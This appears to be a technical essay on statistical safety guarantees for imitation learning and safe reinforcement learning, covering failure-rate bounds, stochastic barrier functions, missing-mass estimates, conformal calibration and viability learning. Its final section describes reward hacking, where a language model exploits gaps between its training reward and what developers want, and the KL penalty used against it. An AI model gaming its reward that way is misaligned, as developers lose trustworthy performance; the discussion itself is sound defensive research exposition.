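When some demonstrators are riskier than others, a clean record is some evidence of safety. Suppose half of all drivers crash on 0.1 percent of trips and the other half on 2 percent. If we keep only drivers with no crash in 50 trips, the share of dangerous drivers falls from 50 to about 28 percent. Choosing demonstrators by their records therefore helps, but it doesn't exclude all the dangerous ones.

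We can also calculate what a clean record rules out. If the true risk per episode is p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, we reject any p for which this chance is below 5 percent, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With 300 failure-free episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent per episode. To lower it to one in a million, we would need about 3 million failure-free episodes. The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, conditions will stay the same, and nobody has removed failed episodes from the log.

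The bound also applies only to the demonstrator's overall behavior. If the demonstrator took some action in only 10 of the 300 episodes, those 10 successes are consistent with a failure risk of up to 26 percent for that action. An agent that takes it in every episode could fail that often.

### Discarding failed runs

If the same action always has the same outcome, deleting failed runs removes unviable actions from the log, provided that the recordings are long enough to show the failure. With random outcomes, it mostly removes the evidence of danger. By Bayes' rule, an action's share of the remaining log is proportional to

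(its original share) × (the probability that a run survives after that action).

Suppose half the recorded drivers at (10, 4) keep their speed for a step and half slow down immediately. Those who keep their speed survive about 96.1 percent of the time, and those who slow down survive about 99.9 percent of the time. After we delete the crashes, keeping speed still makes up 49 percent of the log, and it now appears to succeed every time. An imitator trained on this log keeps its speed almost as often as the original drivers did, and a designer who inspects the log finds no evidence that doing so is risky.

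*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyzes the same problem in return-conditioned imitation. This method trains an imitator to predict the demonstrator's action from the state and the return, which is the total reward the run went on to earn. The designer then specifies a high return, and the imitator does what the demonstrator did in the runs that earned it.

In one example, the demonstrator chooses equally often among three actions. The first always earns 1. The second is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is also a gamble, but it never earns exactly 1. Two-thirds of the runs that earned 1 therefore came from the safe action and one-third from the second action. An imitator asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the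 same.

Their theorem states that this kind of imitator can reliably achieve a goal that occurs in the data if and only if the goal meets one condition. Once we know the actions in a run, learning that the run achieved the goal must give us no further information about how the random events turned out. "Earn 1" fails this condition because achieving it reveals that the gamble paid off. "Don't crash" fails it on the icy road because not crashing is evidence that the car didn't slip.

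Paster and colleagues propose grouping runs by features that don't depend on luck, such as the demonstrator's action, and labeling each run with its group's average return. The imitator then learns from how a choice turns out on average.

| Task | Conditioned on a run's own return | Conditioned on the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
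| The puzzle game *2048* | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The group average is useful for safety only if the data still include the failed runs. The robot navigation method keeps them by using collisions to estimate values while excluding them from policy training. The average also can't reveal a failure that happened in none of the group's runs, so the 3/n limit still applies.

### Bounding the risk with an average

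If the designer knows the probabilities of a policy's possible outcomes, a single function of the state can bound the risk without the full recursion. Suppose a function B is never negative and is at least 1 in every failed state. Suppose also that, from any state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value. Then B is a supermartingale, and the probability of ever failing is at most B(s₀), its value in the starting state.

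To see why, stop each run when it fails and keep its last value of B. The average of B over all runs still never rises, so after T steps it is at most B(s₀). Failed runs each contribute at least 1 to this average, and the other runs contribute at least 0. The average is therefore at least the probability of having failed, which gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ average of B after T steps ≤ B(s₀).

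The right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so the bound holds forever.

If B may rise by up to c per step on average, its average after T steps is at most B(s₀) + cT, and the probability of failure within T steps has the same bound. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) use this version in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* because the version with c = 0 requires the noise to vanish where the system comes to rest. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces this approach to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012. The bound that holds forever comes from an inequality by Jean Ville. Researchers later used this inequality to construct the first stochastic barrier functions, according to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*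 (2025).

The table of crash risks on the icy road gives an example with c = 0. From (10, 4), an attempt to slow down leads to (7, 3) with probability 0.99 and to (6, 4) with probability 0.01. The crash risks in those two states are about 0.02 and 3.9 percent, so the weighted average is 0.06 percent, the same as the risk at (10, 4). The exact failure probability always satisfies the conditions, and any other function that satisfies them is at least as large. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves this kind of comparison by showing, step by step, that a barrier function stays above the failure probability from the exact recursion.

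A car steering in gusty wind is a case with c above zero. The car is x meters from the center of its lane. Each second, the steering halves x, and a gust adds a Gaussian disturbance with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The car fails if it is 1 m or more from the center. The function B = x² is at least 1 at failure, and its average after one second is 0.25x² + 0.01. This exceeds x² by at most 0.01, so c = 0.01. If the car starts 0.2 m from the center, the probability that it fails within a minute is at most 0.04 + 60 × 0.01, or 64 percent.

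A better choice of function gives a much better bound. B = x⁴ is also at least 1 on failure, and its average after one second is

0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003.

This exceeds x⁴ by at most 0.00036, so the bound for one minute is 0.0016 + 60 × 0.00036, or about 2.3 percent. Both bounds are valid, but the true probability is far below one in a billion.

The result also depends on the noise model. If the standard deviation of the gusts is really 0.2 m, c is 16 times as large and the bound rises to about 35 percent.

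### A false guarantee for stochastic barrier functions

In continuous time, Gaussian noise moves the state along a path without jumps, so a barrier function might still seem able to stop the state at the edge of the safe set. Clark (2020) presented a theorem to this effect in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*. As in the deterministic barrier condition, h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. According to the theorem, if the agent always acts so that the average rate of change of h is at least −h, the state stays in the safe set with probability 1. Several other papers relied on this guarantee.

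The theorem is false, as So, Clark and Fan (2023) showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t. The state x follows such a path with no control, and the safe set is x ≥ 0, with h = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −h throughout the safe set. But a path that starts at x = 1 has about a 32 percent chance of crossing zero by time 1 and about a 92 percent chance by time 100.

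The original proof divided time into intervals at the moments when h crossed a chosen level, then used induction to move from each interval to the next. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely many times. The intervals then all shrink to that moment, so the induction never covers any later time.

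*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) had already noted that the theorem contradicted another published result. In the paper's example, a filter that satisfies the condition cancels the motion toward the edge when the state gets there, but the noise remains and can push the state out.

Clark's paper also had a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, which go to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Its proof used the same induction, but So and colleagues found a different one. If B = 1/h and the agent limits the average growth of B, the probability that B exceeds a level K over any fixed period goes to zero as K increases. B would have to become infinite for the state to leave the safe set, so the state leaves with probability zero.

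This gives a corrected condition for h. If σ is the strength of the noise in h, the agent needs

average rate of change of h ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Near the edge the second term vanishes and the first grows without limit. With σ = 1, the agent must raise h at an average rate of about 10 when h = 0.1 and about 100 when h = 0.01.

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a state x that drifts away from zero at rate x and must stay below 1. As x approaches 1, a control force of about −1 is enough without noise, but with noise the reciprocal barrier requires a force that goes to minus infinity.

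If the average upward push on h near the edge is σ²/√h, the push grows without limit as the state approaches the edge, but So and colleagues show that the state still has a positive probability of reaching it. A push of σ²/(2h) is just strong enough to prevent this.

Brakes and motors have limits, so a real system can't meet such a condition all the way to the edge. If an agent acts in discrete steps, Gaussian noise can also carry it past the edge before its next action.

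The original condition does imply a weaker guarantee. Suppose the average rate of change of h is at least −κh, and multiply h by e^(κt), as in the proof for the deterministic case. The average of this product doesn't fall while the state is in the safe set. At time T, runs that have reached the edge contribute 0, and the others contribute at most h_max e^(κT), where h_max is the largest value of h. It follows that

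P(safe until time T) ≥ (h(0)/h_max) · e^(−κT).

(Wang, Meng and colleagues give a similar bound, but their exponent has h_max where it should have κ.) If h starts at half its maximum and κ is 1 per second, the guaranteed probability of safety is 18 percent for one second and about 0.002 percent for ten seconds. The real probability may be much higher, but the condition alone isn't enough to prove it.

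### Keeping many viable actions available

Another way to prepare for random disturbances is to stay where many actions are safe, so that a disturbed action is likely to be safe too. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that entropy regularization, a common technique in reinforcement learning, has this effect. It rewards the agent for choosing randomly as well as for doing the task, and a parameter called the temperature weights the reward for randomness. Entropy regularization is equivalent to penalizing KL divergence from a demonstrator who chooses uniformly at random.

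A safe policy can randomize only among viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of their number. In a grid world with four moves, a state next to a cliff has three viable moves, so the maximum entropy there is ln 3, or about 1.10. Farther from the cliff, all four moves are viable and the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39. A policy rewarded for entropy therefore tends to keep its distance from the cliff. In a grid-world experiment, the agent stayed farther away when the temperature (the weight on entropy) was higher, but it took longer to reach its goal.

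The argument assumes that the agent is limited to viable actions, but the agent usually can't identify these in advance. Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty for failure can replace this limit. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty makes the best policy give every unviable action a probability of at most δ in viable states. That probability never reaches zero, but a large enough penalty also ensures that the policy's most likely action is always viable, so an agent that always takes that action is safe.

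The required penalty can be very large if failure comes long after the mistake that made it inevitable. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a penalty 20 steps away counts for only about 12 percent of its full size. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature, or the reward for randomness eventually outweighs it.

These theorems assume deterministic dynamics, so the evidence that the policies can withstand noise comes from experiments. Massiani and colleagues trained agents without noise, then added random disturbances to their most likely actions. One agent had to lean a pendulum toward a target angle of 40 degrees, where it could no longer have stopped the pendulum from falling. When trained at higher temperatures, it kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A hopping robot also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some high-temperature policies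 made it stand still. The experiments suggest that entropy regularization is an easy way to gain some safety margin, but they don't establish the probability of failure at any given level of noise.

Because they assume unbounded noise, Eisele and colleagues call a state viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. This makes viable actions harder to define. Suppose an agent can always either wait safely or gamble, which causes failure 1 percent of the time and otherwise changes nothing. With δ = 0.01, every gamble starts in a viable state and has a 99 percent chance of ending in one. But an agent that gambles 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of failing. The limit δ must therefore apply to the policy's total risk over all T steps, as it does in Eisele and colleagues' definition of a viable policy.

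One method learns a model of the dynamics from data and trains a safety filter inside that model. The filter learns to avoid both failures and situations where the model is uncertain. The agent then uses the filter while practicing the real task, and the new data improve the model, so the next filter can allow more actions.

The experiments tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. The method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established safe learning methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. It also earned more reward than those methods on the cart task, and about as much as the best of them on the walking task.

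This is strong evidence that the approach makes practice safer, but the experiments don't establish a value of δ. The training objective gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure, and a policy with a long average time to failure can still fail early in many runs. A policy that fails immediately in half of its runs and lasts 600 steps in the other half averages about 300 steps.

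## Estimating support and viability from finite data

A finite log can miss rare outcomes of an action, and also rare actions. So even with deterministic dynamics, a designer who wants to limit an agent to the demonstrator's support has to estimate that support, and the estimate will be wrong in places.

### Two ways to misjudge the support

The estimate can include an action the demonstrator would never take in a given state, or leave out one the demonstrator does take.

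Estimating the support too broadly can directly cause a crash. Suppose the drivers in a log coast when they are 60 m from a wall at 20 m/s, but always brake hard at 45 m. A model that averages over nearby states may allow coasting at 45 m too. After one second of coasting, the car is 25 m from the wall, and it hits the wall at about 12 m/s even if it then brakes fully.

Leaving out an action can make the agent less safe, even though it restricts the agent further, because the missing action may be the only way to recover. Suppose 5 of a log's 10,000 entries show a driver at 20 m/s braking fully with 40 m left. If the designer discards every kind of entry that makes up less than 0.1 percent of the log, all five disappear. Full braking is the only viable action in that state, so an agent that obeys the restriction is certain to crash, while an unrestricted agent could stop.

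Full braking makes up only 0.05 percent of this log, but 100 percent of the entries for that state. A test based on the action's probability in the current state would keep full braking, as long as the estimate for that state is accurate. With only five entries there, a smooth model may rely mostly on the far more numerous entries nearby, in which the drivers brake gently, and so underestimate the probability of full braking. Exempting a backup action, such as full braking, from the test can avoid this error, but it helps only if the agent switches to the backup early enough for it to work.

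### How much behavior the log has missed

The Good-Turing estimate, a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, measures how much of the demonstrator's behavior is still unseen. First divide the log's entries into types, for example by rounding each state and action. The share of future draws whose type is not in the log is then approximately

(number of types that occur exactly once) / (number of draws).

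If 200 types occur exactly once among 10,000 draws, about 2 percent of future draws will be of an unseen type. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain this estimate by leaving out one draw at a time. If we remove one draw from the log and treat it as new, its type is unseen exactly when no other draw shares it. Repeating this for every draw, we find that the share with an unseen type is the share whose type occurs only once, here 200 of 10,000.

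With an unseen share of 2 percent, the chance that 100 independent steps include at least one unseen type is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The estimate of that share is also uncertain. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is at most 0.617/n for n draws, so the typical error with 10,000 draws is up to 0.8 percentage points. If the true unseen share is 1.2 percent, the chance over 100 steps is 70 percent, and if it is 2.8 percent, the chance is 94 percent.

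For very rare behavior, the Good-Turing estimate can be off by a large factor. Suppose every type of behavior is common except one, which has a probability of 1 in 20,000. A log of 10,000 draws misses that type about 61 percent of the time, and the estimate is then zero, so an estimate of zero can't rule out a rare catastrophe. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution.

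The figure of 87 percent also assumes that the steps are independent, but a driver who is on a wet road at one step is usually still on it at the next. If each situation lasts ten steps, 100 steps contain only ten separate draws, and the chance of meeting an unseen type falls to about 18 percent. If each situation lasts for the whole run, the chance is 2 percent. The average number of unseen steps per run is two in all three cases. When situations last longer, fewer runs contain unseen steps, but in those runs the agent has to make more choices in a row that the log doesn't cover.

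Dependence within the log is a bigger problem, because it can make the estimate itself badly wrong. Pananjady and colleagues consider a sequence that usually repeats its last type and occasionally draws one at random from a large number of types. Suppose there are 10,000 types, the log has 10,000 steps, and 1 percent of steps are new draws. The log contains only about 100 types, so 99 percent of behavior is unseen. But most of those types occur many times in a row and only about one occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share is about 0.01 percent. For the same reason, a designer could lower the estimate by logging the same drive ten times as often.

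Pananjady and colleagues correct this by removing each draw's neighbors in time along with the draw itself. The mean squared error of their estimate is roughly the mixing time divided by the number of steps, where the mixing time is the number of steps until the sequence's state is nearly independent of its starting point. Here the mixing time is between 50 and 200 steps, so the 10,000 steps provide only as much information as 50 to 200 independent draws.

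If the log consists of independent runs, we can also leave out a whole run at a time. Suppose 150 of 1,000 runs contain at least one type that no other run contains. Then about 15 percent of the demonstrator's future runs will contain a type that isn't in the log, even if the steps within a run depend strongly on one another.

When states and actions are continuous, no two draws are identical, so every type would occur once. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) instead uses the share of points that are farther than a distance r from every other point to estimate how often a new point will fall outside the balls of radius r around the recorded ones. Robey and colleagues use balls of this kind to certify a barrier function. A larger r makes the log look more complete, but an action counted as "seen" may then differ more from anything the demonstrator did.

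All these estimates give the total share of unseen behavior without identifying it. They also describe the demonstrator's future runs, and an agent that prefers rare situations will meet unseen ones more often than the demonstrator does.

### Density thresholds and ensembles

The designer can decide whether to accept an individual action by testing whether its density under a fitted model of the demonstrator meets a threshold. If the model is exact, every accepted action has at least that density under the demonstrator, but there is no such guarantee if the model is wrong.

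The result can even depend on how the car's motion is measured. Suppose a log contains all speeds from 0 to 20 m/s equally often, so each has a density of 0.05 per m/s. If the designer uses stopping distance, v²/10, instead of speed, the density becomes 0.25/v per meter. A threshold of 0.02 accepts every logged speed under the first measure but rejects those above 12.5 m/s under the second, although the data are the same.

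Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input's density among familiar data is not enough to tell whether it comes from somewhere else, because that also depends on how common the input is there. In their example, familiar numbers are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model that best fits the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, but an unfamiliar number is about 3,000 times more likely to be near 2 than near −2. A model that fits the familiar data better can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the fit of a density model of image features, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

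An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. A designer can reject an action when the networks' predictions of its outcome disagree. This check has no guarantee either, because the networks can all make the same mistake. More data from the demonstrator can also make the predictions agree more everywhere, including where they are wrong. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's last layer. The method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images when given more familiar training data.

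Tests based on a single classifier's uncertainty do poorly too. Li and colleagues tried several on 14 image classifiers and found that, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, the tests also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then scored new images by how far their internal features were from those of familiar images. The test scored a dog as less familiar than a familiar image only 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The training task didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. An imitator can have the same weakness, because it learns whatever helps predict the demonstrator's actions, which may not include what makes a new state dangerous.

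These are hard tests with images from new categories. When a few measured quantities fully describe the state, as for the braking car, there is less that a model could fail to capture. For a robot with a camera, the results are a good reason not to rely on such a test alone.

Unfamiliar situations can also be harmless. The robot monitor in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore passes anything unusual to a second model, which interprets images and text to filter out harmless changes. This reduces false alarms, but the monitor can miss a real danger if the second model misclassifies it as harmless.

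### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold for any score so that the probability of one kind of error, here a false alarm, has a known limit. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies it to detectors that score how abnormal a robot's behavior looks, using the highest score among 19 successful runs as the threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 runs is equally likely, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1/20, or 5 percent.

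This limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would meet the same 5 percent limit while flagging only 5 percent of failures.

To limit missed failures, the designer has to calibrate on failures. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate a safety filter this way in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. A randomly placed block is visible only in the camera image. The filter scores each proposed action and brakes the ball if the score is too high. An action counts as a hazard if it, or the braking after it, makes the ball touch a wall or the block.

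The threshold is the 11th-lowest score among 598 hazards. By the same symmetry argument, a new hazard scores below it with probability at most 11/599, so the filter accepts at most about 1.8 percent of hazards on average. When the filter refuses an action, braking keeps the ball safe if the ball could still stop in time at the start of the step.

A limit of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, which is 49 for a limit of 2 percent and 999,999 for one in a million. A log from a demonstrator who never does anything dangerous contains no hazards, so a designer can't use it for this purpose. The limit applies to each proposed action separately. If one proposal in six is a hazard, about the share in the maze data, the chance of accepting at least one hazard in 100 independent steps can be about 28 percent under a 2 percent limit.

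The error rate for one kind of hazard can also be high even when the average error rate is within its limit. Mootz and colleagues compared filters that use different compressed descriptions of the camera image.

| Description the filter uses | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
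| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's own description omits the block. Its filter still meets the overall limit because most hazards involve walls, but it accepts about one in seven hazards that involve the block.

Mootz and colleagues also measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse under each description. They group similar descriptions and actions into cells and consider a filter that accepts or refuses each cell as a whole. To accept no recorded hazard, this filter has to refuse every cell that contains one, along with any safe actions there. At the resolution they chose, it would refuse at least 96 percent of safe actions with the planner's description and 44 percent with the separate one. A filter that distinguishes actions within a cell can do better, as the table shows, but it can't separate a safe action from a hazard when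 their descriptions are identical.

With the filter that used the separate description, the planner reached the goal in 72 percent of the episodes where it was reachable, the same as with no filter. Contacts with a wall or the block ended about 7 percent of all episodes, down from 48 percent without a filter. This is a useful result, but the limit of 2 percent doesn't apply here because the filter was calibrated on random actions, and the planner's actions aren't random.

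### When the agent changes the test data

An agent's choices determine which states it sees next, so calibration data from a demonstrator may not resemble what the agent encounters. Searching for high-reward actions makes this problem worse. If a filter accepts 2 percent of unsafe actions and the agent considers 50 different unsafe actions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent, assuming independent errors. The agent will take an unsafe action that passes if its predicted reward is the highest.

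Recalibrating on the agent's own runs isn't enough, because the new threshold changes how the agent behaves. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. It corrects the threshold by the most the scores can change when the policy changes, so the designer has to know in advance a limit on how much the scores can change.

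Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the fact that the agent knows its own action probabilities. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose average risk is within the tolerance α, and a new policy π that might not be safe. The agent then acts with probabilities proportional to

min( π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ),

where x is the situation and β limits how much more likely than before an action can become. For example, if the safe policy takes an action once in 1,000 times and β is 20, the limit for that action is 2 percent before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

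To choose β, the method starts near the safe policy and gradually raises β. At each value, it estimates the risk from the safe policy's recorded actions, giving more weight to those the new policy would take more often, and adds one imaginary action with the worst possible outcome. It stops before the estimate exceeds α. The theorem limits the expected risk to α plus a term measuring how much the choice of β depends on any single data point. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

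In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modeled on molecular design. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon violated the problem's constraints, while the method let the researchers control this rate. Moderate control, which tolerated violation rates above 60 percent, also produced slightly better sequences because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a high tolerance would be unacceptable if a violation caused harm.

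The theorem also assumes that the agent's actions don't change which situations arise. This is reasonable for answering separate questions, but not for driving. We could treat a whole run as one action, but the limits on its individual actions would multiply. If each action can be at most 1.1 times as likely as before, a run of 100 actions can be up to about 13,800 times as likely.

Limiting the expected risk still allows some calibration sets to produce a dangerous policy. A method could choose a policy with no risk nine times out of ten and one with a 50 percent risk the tenth time, for an average of 5 percent. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, instead limit the probability of choosing a policy whose risk exceeds a set tolerance. They calculate a margin of error that covers all the candidate policies at once and choose only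 from those whose estimated risk plus this margin is within the tolerance. The practical version of their guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it doesn't ensure safety in the first few.

### Error bounds for learned Lyapunov density models

A Lyapunov density model looks ahead to the lowest density the agent will have to accept. In practice, a network learns it from an estimated density, so errors in either can mislead the agent. Kang and colleagues prove that after K rounds of training, the average error over the recorded state-action pairs is at most

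Rε/(1 − γ) + γᴷM.

Here ε is the largest average fitting error in any round, γ is the discount factor, and M is the largest gap between the initial values and the correct ones. The second term shrinks to zero as training continues, but the first remains because each round learns from the previous round's output. With γ = 0.9, the first term is 10Rε.

R, called recoverability, is the largest factor by which the data density can rise along any path. If an agent can get from a pair with density 0.001 to one with density 0.1, R is at least 100. If rare states never lead back to familiar ones, R is small.

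This definition of R appears to be backwards. Suppose a state with 99 percent of the data always leads to a state with the other 1 percent, where the system stays. The density never rises, so R = 1. Now let every round overestimate the rare state's value by 0.5. The average fitting error is only 0.005, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.05 once training has converged. But the common state's value depends on the rare state's, so it is too high by 0.45, which makes the average error about 0.45 as well. The bound does hold if R is instead defined as the largest factor by which paths starting from recorded pairs can visit any pair more often than it appears in the log. That factor is 100 in this example.

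Their second result concerns the densities the agent will meet later. Suppose the agent takes an action that the learned model rates as safe for density c. After enough training, for every later step t, some sequence of actions satisfies

ln P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ · ( ln c − Rεe^η / (c(1 − γ)) ) − η,

where η is the largest error in the estimated log density, and R needs the same correction. The fitting error is divided by c because an average can hide a large error at a rare pair. An average error of 0.001 could be an error of 0.01 at a pair with 10 percent of the data, or 1 at a pair with 0.1 percent.

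The factor γ⁻ᵗ grows with time, and ln c is negative, so the guaranteed density falls very quickly. The table shows this for c = 0.1 with no estimation errors.

| Step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.078 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.000000006 | 0.060 | 0.1 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 0.0019 | 0.1 |

With γ = 0.9, the guarantee is almost useless after 20 steps. Replanning restarts the count only if the agent can find another action that passes, and a discounted model doesn't ensure that it can.

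Kang and colleagues also prove a version for γ = 1, in which the guarantee doesn't weaken over time. This version requires the system to settle within J steps, after which looking further ahead makes almost no difference. The fitting-error term is then RJεe^η/c. With R = 5, J = 10, ε = 0.001, c = 0.1 and an exact density model, the guaranteed density falls from 0.1 to about 0.06 and stays there.

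Both versions assume a limit η on the density model's error at every state and action, including those with little data. Kang and colleagues extend the results to density models that are accurate only with high probability. But the results on unfamiliar images suggest that a density model can fit its own data well and still be unreliable on other data.

### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang's Monotone Viability Learning learns which states are viable without a density model. It starts with the set of all non-failure states. In each round k, it counts a recorded transition as good if it leads safely into the previous round's set. A network then estimates p̂ₖ(s), the probability that the demonstrator's action in state s gives a good transition. The method keeps the states in the previous set for which p̂ₖ(s) is at least a threshold p_min, along with every recorded state that was followed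 by at least k safe steps in its own run.

Wang and Zhang point out that a later round can remove a doomed state that an earlier round wrongly kept, but a viable state that is wrongly removed never returns. Transitions into that state then count as bad, so the states before it may be removed too. The rule that protects recorded states limits this damage. When they left it out, average cost rose and reward fell on eight of their test tasks.

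Their theorem assumes deterministic transitions and the three conditions under which the exact recursion converges to the viability kernel. Let C be a set of non-failed states in which the demonstrator always has at least probability α of safely staying in C. Suppose the network never overestimates a probability by more than ε₊ or underestimates it by more than ε₋. If

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then every learned set contains all of C, and the set after round k contains only states from which the agent can stay safe for k steps. The limit of the learned sets therefore lies inside the viability kernel.

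Each half of the condition prevents one kind of error. If no action from a state leads into the previous set, the true probability is 0 and the estimate is at most ε₊, which is below p_min, so the method removes the state. For a state in C, the estimate is at least α − ε₋, which is at least p_min, so the method keeps the state. With α = 0.2 and errors of up to 0.05 in both directions, any p_min above 0.05 and up to 0.15 works. If the errors add up to α or more, no threshold works.

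Emergency braking can pass this test even if it is rare in the log, because the test uses the probability of an action in the current state, and a careful driver with no margin left brakes fully every time. But the error limits must hold in every state still in the set, including emergencies, where the network has little data to learn from.

With random dynamics, the learned set can extend beyond the viability kernel. If every action in a state leads to a crash half the time and to a parked car otherwise, the probability of a good transition is 0.5, so the state passes Wang and Zhang's usual threshold of 0.1. Their check on actions requires an estimated success probability of at least 0.99. Even if those estimates are exact, 100 independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 have a 63 percent chance of including at least one bad transition.

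They tested the learned set on a Dubins car, a simple model that moves at constant speed and can only steer, near a round obstacle. They computed the correct set on a fine grid. They compared their method with FISOR, which learns discounted safety values from the same 200,000 transitions, and FVI, which uses the known dynamics. Overlap is the number of states in both the learned and correct sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.

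| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The new method has the best overlap, but FISOR accepted no unsafe states in the test, which may matter more if a crash is very harmful. The data came from random and extreme steering, with many starts near the obstacle. A careful demonstrator's log would contain far less information about the edge of the viability kernel.

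The cost limit on the 17 benchmark tasks was 10 per episode, and the new method averaged between 0 and 1.1. Its average was zero, to the precision reported, on five tasks and above zero on the other twelve. These costs are low, but the method's stated goal is no violations at all. Each result came from 60 episodes, and even 60 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

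The benchmarks also suggest that too strict a threshold can be unsafe. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 lowered both cost and reward. At 0.3, reward fell further but cost rose. Wang and Zhang suggest that very strict thresholds exclude useful viable states, which could include those the drone needs to recover.

Keswani and colleagues report that a rival method, FOCAL, met the average cost limit on the same 17 tasks and nine others. On the shared tasks, FOCAL's average cost per episode was about 0.9 for the robot tasks and 3.5 for the driving tasks, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 for Monotone Viability Learning in separate experiments. They acknowledge that FOCAL's filter reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them.

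FOCAL proposes several actions, discards those with a predicted violation and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If all of them have a predicted violation, it takes the one with the smallest. Near the edge of the estimated safe region, it proposes only the most typical actions for the current state. This improved the balance of cost and reward on the four tasks tested. But if the only way to recover is an action that the demonstrator rarely takes in that state, FOCAL may never propose it.

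## Reward-seeking agents held close to an imitator

A language model that has learned to predict human writing is an imitator. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning so that its answers earn a higher reward. The reward may come from a model that predicts people's preferences, a rule, such as rewarding programs that pass their tests, or another language model acting as a judge. None of these measures exactly what the developers want, and a model can learn to exploit the difference, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a widely adopted defense is to penalize the model for drifting from the imitator it started as.

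### The KL penalty

Training with this penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy of the starting model, called the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain that its main purpose is to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is reasonably accurate.

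The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π(answer)/π₀(answer)) over the answers the trained model gives. It adds up over tokens, the words or parts of words the model produces one at a time. A model that averages 0.01 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

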